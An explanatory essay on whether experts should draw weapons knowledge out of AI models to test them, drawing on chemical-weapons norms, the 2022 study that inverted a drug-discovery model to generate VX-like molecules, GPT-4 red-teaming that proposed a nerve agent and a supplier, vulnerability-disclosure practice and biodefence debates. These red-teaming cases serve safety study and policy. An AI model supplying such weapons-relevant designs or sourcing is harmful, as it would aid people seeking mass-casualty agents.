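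In November 2026, Britain's representative told members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the treaty. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* blames Russia above all, accusing it of carrying out the Novichok attack of 2018, poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, probably killing him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024, and using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies using chemical weapons, and Britain is not a neutral observer. But the OPCW's own analysis confirmed the nerve agents used in the 2018 and 2020 attacks, although it didn't name the culprits.

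Price's defenders can answer that people also break laws against murder without making murder acceptable. The Syrian and Russian governments denied the attacks rather than defending gas as a legitimate weapon, which suggests that they expected others to condemn it. But a denial is easy to make and doesn't help the victims. The record disproves the claim that the taboo reliably prevents use, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the taboo makes governments hide what they do.

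The taboo can't be a natural instinct of chemists either, because states could build these arsenals only with trained chemists working for them. Fritz Haber, who led Germany's gas programme in the First World War, received a Nobel Prize for work on ammonia that made modern fertilisers possible. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* credits that work with probably saving billions of people from starvation. Price was also writing about governments, so his book can't establish how a chemist feels when she types a question about nerve agents. The best evidence for that comes from chemists who have tried something similar.

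### The drug-discovery study of 2022

In 2020, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak. The company looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, and the organisers wanted a talk on how someone might misuse its kind of software, Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported. The host was Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina told Radiolab (2022) that the invitation surprised them and that they had never thought about misuse. Part of the attraction was a trip to Switzerland, though the meeting eventually took place on Zoom.

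Urbina and Ekins needed something to present, so they ran a test on their own software. It normally proposes molecules that it predicts will treat a disease and penalises those it predicts will be poisonous. They reversed the penalty, so that the software favoured poisonous molecules, and steered it towards compounds like VX. The subtitle of the resulting paper, which Ekins reproduced in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, describes "a thought experiment" that "evolved into a computational proof". They wrote the paper with Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons policy at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022.

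In less than six hours, a server at the company generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX and several other known chemical warfare agents. Many others were new, and the software predicted some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. HotHardware's *Researchers Claim An AI Developed 40K Lethal Chemical Weapons* quotes the researchers as calling this unexpected, because they hadn't included these nerve agents in the training data.

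The team used software to predict the toxicity of the 40,000 molecules but never tested it in a laboratory. A weapon also has to be stable enough to store and spread, and someone has to be able to make it. For most of the new molecules, nobody knows whether they meet any of these requirements. The study is stronger evidence that software can quickly find structures that look dangerous than that it can provide a usable poison.

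Ekins's team chose not to make any of the molecules or use the software that could have suggested how to make them. They published the finding but withheld the new structures. The US biosecurity advisory board had at first asked the bird flu researchers for similar restraint, whereas Ekins's team chose it on their own.

They were still uncomfortable. They wrote that just designing the molecules had crossed a grey moral boundary, and that they could erase the files but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They feared they had turned a medical tool into a generator of poisons. Ekins told WRAL TechWire he was struck by how easily he could get such data from public sources with off-the-shelf technology. When he presented the results to the Spiez conference, he recalled, "you could almost hear a pin drop". He later met officials from the White House science office, the CIA, the Defense Department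 and the State Department.

Among other remedies, the authors recommended the Hague Ethical Guidelines as a model for companies that use AI in drug discovery, better ethics training for students, and a way to report suspicious work to the authorities. They turned to the chemists' codes after their experiment had alarmed them. They were experienced drug designers, and their earlier indifference suggests that the codes hadn't reached computational chemists very effectively, though this evidence comes from only one company.

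An Asimov Press essay is more sceptical about the alarm. It points out that doctors learned from mustard gas injuries how to treat some blood cancers, so a poison may also lead to a medicine, depending on how people use it. The treaty rests on a similar idea. This argument doesn't quite answer Ekins's worry, though, because someone who has already decided to do harm would find a long list of candidates useful.

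### Andrew White and GPT-4

Later in 2022, Andrew White did something comparable with a general-purpose chatbot when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. He told Murgia of the *Financial Times* that he had the model suggest a new nerve agent, and that after he connected it to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it found a place that might make the compound.

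White worked only on a computer. In the example OpenAI published in the GPT-4 system card, the tester used the same kind of connected system to look for alternatives to a known leukaemia drug. This was a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs skills similar to the dangerous one. Readers could therefore see how the system linked its steps without seeing it applied to a weapon.

White said publicly that he expected the technology to help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but that he also thought there was a significant risk that people would use it for dangerous chemistry. He didn't publish the compound.

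The two cases differ in who was responsible for the results. Ekins's team tested its own product and decided where to stop and what to publish. White worked for a developer that wanted to see the worst the model could produce, received his results and could change the model before its release. That made his test easier to justify as protective work, but it left a company with a record he couldn't erase. White, Urbina and Ekins all stopped at designs on a screen, and none of them published the most dangerous details. These three chemists are a small sample who chose to talk about their work, and others may have stopped much earlier.

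### What OPCW and its advisers make of AI

The OPCW became interested in AI well before most of its members had any policy on it. In October 2024 it held a conference in Morocco with 190 participants, and in January 2025 a working group of its scientific advisory board began a one-year study. That April the Director-General told the board that AI remained a priority but asked its members to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). In June 2026 the organisation's annual workshop in Seoul on peaceful chemistry dealt specifically with AI for the first time (Indian Chemical News, *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul*, 2026). At another international workshop, in Hangzhou in September, a Chinese vice minister offered to help develop AI tools that would support the ban (eHangzhou, *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods*, 2026).

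The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and published its report in March 2026. The group explained that would-be makers of chemical weapons used to need skills that come only from long practice, such as fixing a failed reaction or making it work on a larger scale. They also struggled to get ingredients and equipment. AI tools can now do some of the planning, and automated laboratories could let people run experiments remotely with less expertise. The group cited the Urbina study as evidence that such tools can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals.

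The group cautiously favoured testing. It listed evaluations before release, along with identity checks and filters, among the measures that might suit companies selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. The idea came from a paper on biological models, and the group said only that similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry. A chemist unsure whether the profession approves of such tests can still point to the treaty organisation's own advisers.

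The group also advised OPCW's staff to explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, and to look for ways of making such agents that current controls would miss, so that inspectors could prepare for them. Some defence researchers already do related work. Keunhong Jeong, whom OPCW (2026) names among the group's specialists, co-wrote a 2022 paper that predicted the toxicity of possible nerve agents. Its stated aim was to prepare for unknown agents. The treaty permits research for protection, so the recommendation is consistent with it. But OPCW would then hold the same sort of information that Urbina and Ekins chose not to produce, and would have to keep it secret.

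The group also wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI. Its suggested signs include questions about scheduled chemicals without a legitimate purpose, risky requests that a user repeats or escalates, and anonymous access for sensitive work. A thorough tester would show several of these signs. She would ask about scheduled chemicals, rephrase her request when the model refused, and perhaps use an account that hid her identity so that the developer's staff didn't treat her differently. Someone monitoring the system who didn't know about the test could easily mistake her for an attacker, so she has a practical reason to get the purpose and limits of the test in writing before she starts.

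## Why do security researchers regard disclosing a weakness as a duty?

Security researchers who probe other people's software can look like attackers, and companies have sometimes responded to their reports with legal threats. Many researchers kept reporting flaws because they thought silence was worse. A flaw endangers everyone who runs the software, usually only the maker can repair it, and a criminal may already have found it. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks, lists coordinated disclosure as a duty in its code of ethics. The codes for virologists and chemists contain no comparable duty to reveal a dangerous method. Security researchers have argued mostly about how much to reveal and how soon.

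### The quarrel over full disclosure

In 1988 a self-copying program disabled a good part of the early internet, and the US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC took reports of flaws in private, passed them to the vendor (the company that made the software) and generally published nothing until the vendor had a repair, or *patch*. Some vendors took many months. From 1993, researchers who did not want to wait could use Bugtraq, a mailing list where they described flaws in detail, often with an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for a patch became known as *full disclosure*.

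Supporters of public disclosure had a good argument. A vendor that can keep a flaw secret has little reason to spend money on fixing it, and public embarrassment gives it a reason. Administrators who know the details can test their own systems and switch off the vulnerable feature before a patch exists. Other researchers can check the claim and learn from it. Secrecy mostly kept the victims uninformed, because criminals were already trading flaws among themselves.

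CERT/CC moved towards this position in October 2000, when it announced in a message to Bugtraq that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Some critics thought that was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger CERT staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

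The best-known statement of the vendors' case came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center. In the summer of 2001, a program called Code Red spread by itself to more than 350,000 computers in under a day, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. That October, Culp's essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* argued that people who wrote such programs worked from blueprints that researchers had given them. Administrators, he said, need to know that a patch exists and how to install it, but not how the attack works. He added that if published exploits were meant to frighten people into patching, Code Red showed that they had failed. Culp wanted researchers to keep finding and reporting flaws but stop publishing instructions for using them.

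Many in the field were furious. The eWeek editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes and mocked the idea that researchers could just "whisper the problems to Microsoft" and expect a prompt fix.

Code Red supports part of each argument. Microsoft had not been stalling, so more pressure on it would not have protected anyone. But withholding the details might not have helped much either. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that attackers study patches and quickly work out from them the details that vendors and researchers tried to withhold.

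### From private report to public detail

Most of the field settled on a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, in which a researcher reports a weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishes later, usually by a deadline. Some people use the term only for arrangements in which the vendor alone chooses the publication date.

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo app mishandles certain damaged pictures, and that someone could use this to take over a phone. Her report would normally go through these steps:

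1. She confirms the flaw on her own phone and writes a report with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
2. She sends it privately to the app's vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer, she can ask CERT/CC to help.
3. The vendor's engineers carry out *triage*: they check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and decide how soon to deal with it.
4. They write and test a patch while the deadline runs. If other companies have built the same code into their products, a coordinator may bring them in too. During this period, the *embargo*, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet.
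5. The vendor releases the patch with an *advisory*, a notice that names the affected versions and explains what users should do. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
6. The researcher publishes the technical detail, sometimes at once and sometimes after users have had time to install the patch.

According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the organization may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. A reporter whose vendor has stopped responding can also warn the vendor and then publish alone.

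The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 29147, is mainly a guide for vendors. Under its 2018 edition, a vendor should give outsiders a clear way to submit reports, acknowledge those reports, keep the senders informed and publish advisories that tell users how to protect themselves. It sets no universal waiting period before publication. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and fix flaws internally. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

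### How long should a vendor have?

CERT/CC has kept its 45-day disclosure deadline for a quarter of a century. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it calls this "a pretty tough deadline" for a large vendor and doubts that a shorter one would help. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system. One reason it gives for not waiting indefinitely is that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

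Project Zero has the best evidence that deadlines work. Its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. The team then adopted a 90-day limit. By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 flaws under that limit and published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline, including any short extension, for 95.5 per cent. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, with no comparison group, and the team accepts that some vendors handled its reports faster at the expense of reports without a deadline.

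One objection is that publishing an unpatched flaw endangers users. Project Zero's answer was that most of its reports describe only one part of a working attack. An attacker would have to find the other parts and make them reliable, and anyone able to do that could probably have found a flaw without help. This answer depends on skilled labour being scarce, which is much less true now that AI models can do some of the work.

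Project Zero changed its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026. Until then, it gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 days to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. A few exceptions remain, including flaws that attackers are already using, for which Google's general policy sets a seven-day deadline.

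Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. The extra 30 days therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. Vendors the team consulted replied that a sudden change would expose flaws while they were still improving their procedures. They also warned that engineers might neglect worse flaws reported by others, or stop trying to meet a deadline they were bound to miss. Project Zero kept the shorter limits but phased them in.

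Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which will shorten its 90-day window in January 2027 to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The company gives similar reasons, but it will still normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero now considers pointless. The two also disagree about whether vendors should get longer to fix less serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

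### What a researcher may not do

The duty to disclose doesn't give a researcher the right to break into any system she likes. Taking apart a copy of a program on her own computer is very different from attacking a company's live server, which holds other people's data. She needs permission to test the server, and that permission has a *scope*, a list of the systems she may test and the methods she may use. Anthropic applies the same distinction to its own research under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It examines open-source software, whose code anyone may read, and looks at closed software only with appropriate authorisation.

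Researchers also expect one another to stop testing once they have shown that a flaw exists. If a flaw lets one customer read another's records, a researcher can demonstrate it by creating two accounts and reading one from the other. Downloading the whole customer database would prove nothing more, and it would harm people who never agreed to be part of the test. The same reasoning rules out knocking a service offline to show that it's possible.

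Professional codes support these limits but do not settle every case. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its 2018 code to avoid harm and to report signs of danger in a system, but also warns that careless reporting can do harm. The code binds only members. It allows them to access a system without authorisation only when the public good compels it, which leaves a conscientious researcher some room to argue that such access is justified.

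Companies that want reports often run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The browser company Netscape ran one of the earliest in 1995. The rules normally define the scope and rank flaws by seriousness, and the company often promises not to sue anyone who follows them. The reward gives researchers a reason to report a flaw to the vendor instead of selling it to someone who would use it. Vendors also get many worthless submissions. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to validate each flaw and send a working demonstration, and it may reject AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. Joining a programme can also restrict what a researcher may publish. CERT/CC advises people to check for a non-disclosure agreement before they report a flaw.

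Without a company's promise, an American researcher's legal risk depends largely on how prosecutors read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases if the evidence showed that the person was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. That means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if he calls himself a researcher.

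The policy officially recognized that good-faith hacking exists, but it protects researchers less than a change in the law would. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

### Too many flaws in 2026

Disclosure customs developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert days or weeks. Silvanovich writes that her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

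Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Between November 2025 and 2 November 2026, its models found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, roughly one in eight. Patches take time, so that share should rise. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports to *maintainers* (the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software) without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic and its partners also had many confirmed flaws that they had lacked the capacity to report.

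Anthropic has also struggled to meet its own 90-day deadline. In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten unpublished findings had already passed it (Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high-severity and critical flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

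Maintainers had been discussing since the spring whether embargoes still made sense. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a public mailing list for open-source security, described a constant flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find a flaw that a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He also worried that chatbot companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot to help write a patch might leak the flaw to other users.

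Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, defended embargoes. He thought the expense of finding a flaw mattered, because others could easily repeat a discovery made with a small model on a home computer, but not one that took tens of thousands of dollars and a powerful model. He argued that dropping the embargo would not produce a patch any sooner and would turn routine repairs into emergencies, which take maintainers far more time. He was less worried about leaks through training, since the mailing list's embargoes last at most 14 days and companies take much longer than that to train a model.

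Alan Coopersmith of Oracle observed in May that maintainers of other projects facing similar floods, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), seemed to share Stanley's view (Coopersmith, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). One participant in the thread had begun leaving unnecessary details out of his public descriptions of patches. Another complained that people who build products on the code would then miss important fixes. Stanley ended by saying he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

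An incident that spring, described in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), showed how easily an embargo can fail. Hyunwoo Kim realised that the repairs for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were inadequate. Kim posted a new patch in the open, as Linux developers usually do, but explained its significance only to a closed list of security engineers. Someone outside the list noticed the patch, worked out its purpose and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

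Still, the records of one private list suggest that embargoes have survived. Openwall, which runs the list that Linux distributors use to prepare patches together, counted 139 reports from January to October 2026. All were under embargo, for a median of 6.73 days, compared with 7.01 days in the first seven months of 2025. Reports had roughly doubled over the same months, but the people who sent them kept flaws secret for about as long as before. Maintainers who have abandoned embargoes have no reason to use the list, however, so its records can't be used to count them.

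Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that most of the AI-found bugs sent to the kernel's security list were duplicates and that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*. His complaint also supports shorter disclosure deadlines, because if several people report the same flaw, attackers can probably find it too.

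But people can't necessarily repair flaws faster just because they find them faster. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Project Zero's records give this worry some support. In early November, its *Reporting Transparency* listed nearly 60 reports from 2026 as closed, and vendors had dealt with only about a third of them within 30 days. Six other flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a patch, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The shorter deadlines may push vendors to improve, as the original one apparently did, but until vendors improve, Project Zero will probably publish more unpatched flaws.

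### The conditions that make disclosure work

Others have applied this procedure to AI models and, in Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, to a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders. It developed around features of ordinary software that make disclosure easier, the first being that someone is usually responsible for fixing a flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows knows that Microsoft can repair it and has a reputation to protect. The procedure works less well when a volunteer has abandoned the code or when hundreds of products contain the same flawed code, which is why coordinators such as CERT/CC exist.

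The owner must also be able to send out a repair. A company can write a patch once and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. But Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, points out that when a chip supplier sends a patch to a phone manufacturer, the phone's user is no safer until she downloads and installs the update. Each company in between adds to the delay.

Disclosure also requires that other people can check a claim without hurting anyone. An engineer can test a reported flaw on a spare computer and wipe the machine afterwards. The security firms that checked Anthropic's findings could reproduce each flaw this way. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding while the details are still secret. When it releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company hasn't altered the record.

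Finally, the harm from an ordinary software flaw is usually limited. It affects only machines that run the vulnerable code, and their owners can disconnect them, restore lost files and install the patch. There are serious exceptions, such as WannaCry, a self-copying program that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. A flaw in the controls of a power grid could do more harm. But attackers can't use a flaw to reach a machine that has been patched against it, so the danger from publishing the flaw normally shrinks over time as more machines are patched.

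## Is it right to draw out weapons knowledge in order to test a model?

Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, advise students on an introductory pandemics course against brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology, such as by red teaming. This advice would surprise a security researcher. They generally discourage the practice even among a few trusted people who are careful with secrets. They argue that an engineer can usually patch a software flaw with some effort, but fixing a particular weakness in biological defences will often be far harder. Knowing about one threat also may not change anyone's plans, because cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines help against many threats at once.

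The published tests of AI models that Bakerlee and Alexanian knew of in March 2024 seemed fairly responsible to them, partly because a finding could lead directly to better safeguards or prompt policymakers to act. Those tests also examined whether models made known kinds of misuse easier, not whether they enabled new ones. That is less true now, since Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview also covered new weapons. Bakerlee and Alexanian had warned that information about models' ability to suggest novel biological weapons could itself be hazardous.

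### The case for testing

A virologist who agrees to test a model could defend her decision like this:

1. The developer will release the model whether or not she takes part.
2. Someone could use it to cause serious harm.
3. Only an expert can recognise which answers would really help that person.
4. The developer will act on what she finds.
5. The developer can keep the record of the test safe.

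If all these claims are true, it's hard to see whom she would protect by refusing. But each is open to doubt, and some are difficult to reconcile with others.

A virologist who says the developer will release the model anyway may mean that it would hire another virologist. In that case her refusal changes little. But if the developer would release the model whatever the tests found, her findings can at most improve the safeguards. It is also hard for her to argue both that she is replaceable and that only experts can do the work. If most of the few qualified people declined, the company might have to delay the model or release it without being able to say that specialists had examined it.

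Some groups have wanted biological weapons, including Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make them in the 1990s. But one expert interviewed for *Anonymous answers*, a series by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks stories about killing a billion people from a garage are fantasy. The expert says the attempt would take years, cost a lot and probably end in arrest. A good model might shorten the work, though it can't supply a laboratory or hide suspicious purchases. Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which makes misuse more plausible but doesn't establish how likely an attack is.

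An expert is the right person to judge whether a model's answer would work, but she doesn't always have to ask for dangerous answers. A developer can learn a good deal from harmless proxy tasks or exam questions it already has. If those are enough to show what the model knows, asking for weapons knowledge adds danger without any benefit. They aren't always enough, because a model may do well on the harmless task and badly on the dangerous one, or the reverse.

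Testers can reasonably hope that the developer will act on what they find, since Lauren Kahn saw GPT-4's answers become considerably safer during the months she tested it. But the company that pays for a test usually also decides what counts as a problem. A virologist can ask beforehand what result would delay the release, who makes that decision and whether she will hear the outcome. If the answers are vague, she should expect to do less good. She should expect to do even less if the developer plans to let anyone download the model, because users can then remove many of the safeguards.

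Bakerlee and Alexanian are sceptical that anyone can reliably vet people for trustworthiness. They cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. A text log of a model's answers is also easier to copy than a microbe. The developer can reduce the risk by restricting access to the log and deleting answers after grading. A successful fix to the model makes the old log more sensitive, because the log then contains answers that a thief can't get from the public model.

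### Hazardous text and trained people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a fact that is already available but few people have noticed.

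A tester's log can create all of these hazards. It may contain a workable protocol, or a promising approach that an attacker had not considered. The risk ratings create an attention hazard, because a thief can use them to choose which of several hundred answers to read. An expert's correction of a model's wrong answer can also be an information hazard, even though the wrong answer isn't one in itself.

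Public warnings can also draw the attention of people who want to cause harm. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying how simple the weapons were to produce. A developer that announces an alarming test result takes some of the same risk, even if it leaves out every technical detail.

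Gregory Lewis and colleagues tried to turn such concerns into practical advice in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They recommend that scientists anticipate the hazard before starting, compare how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most favours the good ones. Telling a developer privately about a dangerous answer fits that advice well, because the developer can change the model. Anticipating the hazard is harder in open-ended probing, because the tester is trying to find out what the model will produce.

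Lewis and colleagues also discuss a case in which caution had drawbacks. In 2013, scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Other researchers later showed that an existing antitoxin worked. If they had been able to study the toxin sooner, they might have ended the alarm earlier.

The experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed disagree about how openly to share dangerous information. One is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it. Another points out that companies screening DNA orders don't get the government's full list of dangerous sequences, so secrecy hampers the people who are supposed to stop an attack. A third suspects that some biosecurity experts have made serious mistakes that nobody can correct, because so few people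 are allowed to see their reasoning. A developer that kept all its test results secret would risk the same problem.

Testing also trains the people who do it. A virologist with decades of experience probably learns little about viruses from a chatbot, but she may get better at planning an attack, which her ordinary work never required. The concern is greater in uplift studies, whose participants have no weapons background and may leave knowing more. Organisers can substitute a harmless procedure, and most participants have no wish to hurt anyone, but organisers can't make them forget what they learned.

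A developer can use an expert's name or professional standing to make a release look safer than it is. Readers may take "virologists tested this model" to mean that virologists approved it. A tester can reduce this risk by insisting on the right to disagree publicly. But if she refuses the job, the developer may hire someone less critical.

### When one person is enough

Suppose any one of several well-meaning people could take a step alone, and each judges separately, and perhaps wrongly, whether it would do good. The step will happen if the most optimistic of them favors it, so the group is more likely to do something harmful than a typical member deciding alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this *the unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper.

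Bakerlee and Alexanian give the example of 24 people who each think of the same dangerous idea and keep quiet, until a twenty-fifth spreads it irreversibly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 25 has a 4 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the idea is safe to share. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one shares it is about 64 per cent.

Experts have argued over a 2018 paper in which Canadian scientists described rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Lewis asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse. One of the experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews argued instead that the risk from synthesised poxviruses was getting too little attention and that publicity could help get governments to act.

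Recruitment can create a similar problem. A developer that needs five virologists can ask fifty and hire the five who object least to the work. Some of the other forty-five may have declined because they were busy, but others may have seen a danger that the five missed. The curse is weaker here than in the horsepox case because the developer can keep test results private, while publication is harder to undo.

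Bostrom and his co-authors want people in this position to give weight to what others in the group think, ideally by talking to them. Bakerlee and Alexanian likewise tell newcomers to consult experienced colleagues before they act. A tester should do this before she signs a non-disclosure agreement like the one for OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, and she can ask a colleague whether to take the job without mentioning any pathogens.

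The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to test models. If several companies have similar models, the most optimistic company may release first. Outside experts who doubt that its model is safe can correct that optimism, if the company listens to them.

### The biodefence dispute

In 2004, American experts began a very similar argument about whether the government should imitate biological attacks to defend against them. Supporters called this work *threat characterisation*. It included writing attack scenarios, modelling attacks on computers and, most controversially, making dangerous agents in the laboratory to test existing defences.

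The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. A White House memorandum that year still allowed research into "offensive aspects" if it was needed to develop defences, but did not specify which research. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Christian Enemark quotes the head of the army's infectious disease institute, who said in the 1980s that it would be absurd to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies.

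By the late 1990s, other parts of the government were less restrained. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* describes three secret projects that *The New York Times* revealed a week before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Clear Vision, a CIA contractor rebuilt a small Soviet biological bomb and used harmless microbes to test how it would spread its contents. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a mock weapons plant with equipment anyone could buy. Project Jefferson was a plan to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax and test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The government had left all three out of its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

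The dispute became public because of a slide presentation. On 9 February 2004, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, deputy director of the new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, spoke at a military workshop on pest control in Florida. One slide listed the centre's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe an offensive weapons programme. The planned research also included red teaming, which Leitenberg (2009) describes as duplicating threat scenarios.

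Three critics responded that spring in *Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, online edition 2016), warning that other countries might see the centre's work as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Milton Leitenberg was an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland. James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Richard Spertzel had worked for the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons.

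Leitenberg was blunter when he spoke to Goodman for *Biodefense cost and consequence* (2004). He said that the convention bans "developing" biological agents but doesn't define the word, and that he could not see what the country still needed to learn about packaging and dispersal after running its own weapons programme. He thought that detailed computer modelling of production methods had already crossed the line. His objection therefore extended to work that, like testing an AI model, involves no microbes.

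Officials answered that purpose made the difference. Anthony Fauci told Goodman that the Soviet Union had trained people to make weapons, whereas the United States trained them to make countermeasures. Colonel Gerald Parker of the Department of Homeland Security promised that the centre would not make microbes more dangerous for "what-if" studies. He added that it might have to if reliable information showed that someone else already had.

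Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, made the fullest case for the programme. They argued that threat assessors often work with unclear or late information, while scientific advances and crude terrorist methods keep adding to the list of possible threats. They said the government needs a way to decide which threats deserve money, and experiments can show which hazards are real. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) quotes their view that such a programme would probably need strict rules to keep it legal.

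Tucker doubted that the experiments would identify the right threats. He warned of *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that an enemy would approach a technical problem as the analyst does. He also thought that trusted insiders were a greater danger than burglars, and that rival countries might respond to American research with their own. He preferred defences that work against many agents and the ability to develop drugs quickly for new threats.

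Some historical evidence supports Tucker. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes an American committee that argued in 1942 that defence requires knowledge of offence. The committee had little intelligence about the enemy and assumed that Germany had a biological weapons programme, but Germany had none. Japan was dropping plague-infested fleas, a kind of attack the Americans were not preparing for. The American programme had cost more than $44 million by the end of the war. Its only successful vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest, came from a project that began without any study of the virus as a weapon.

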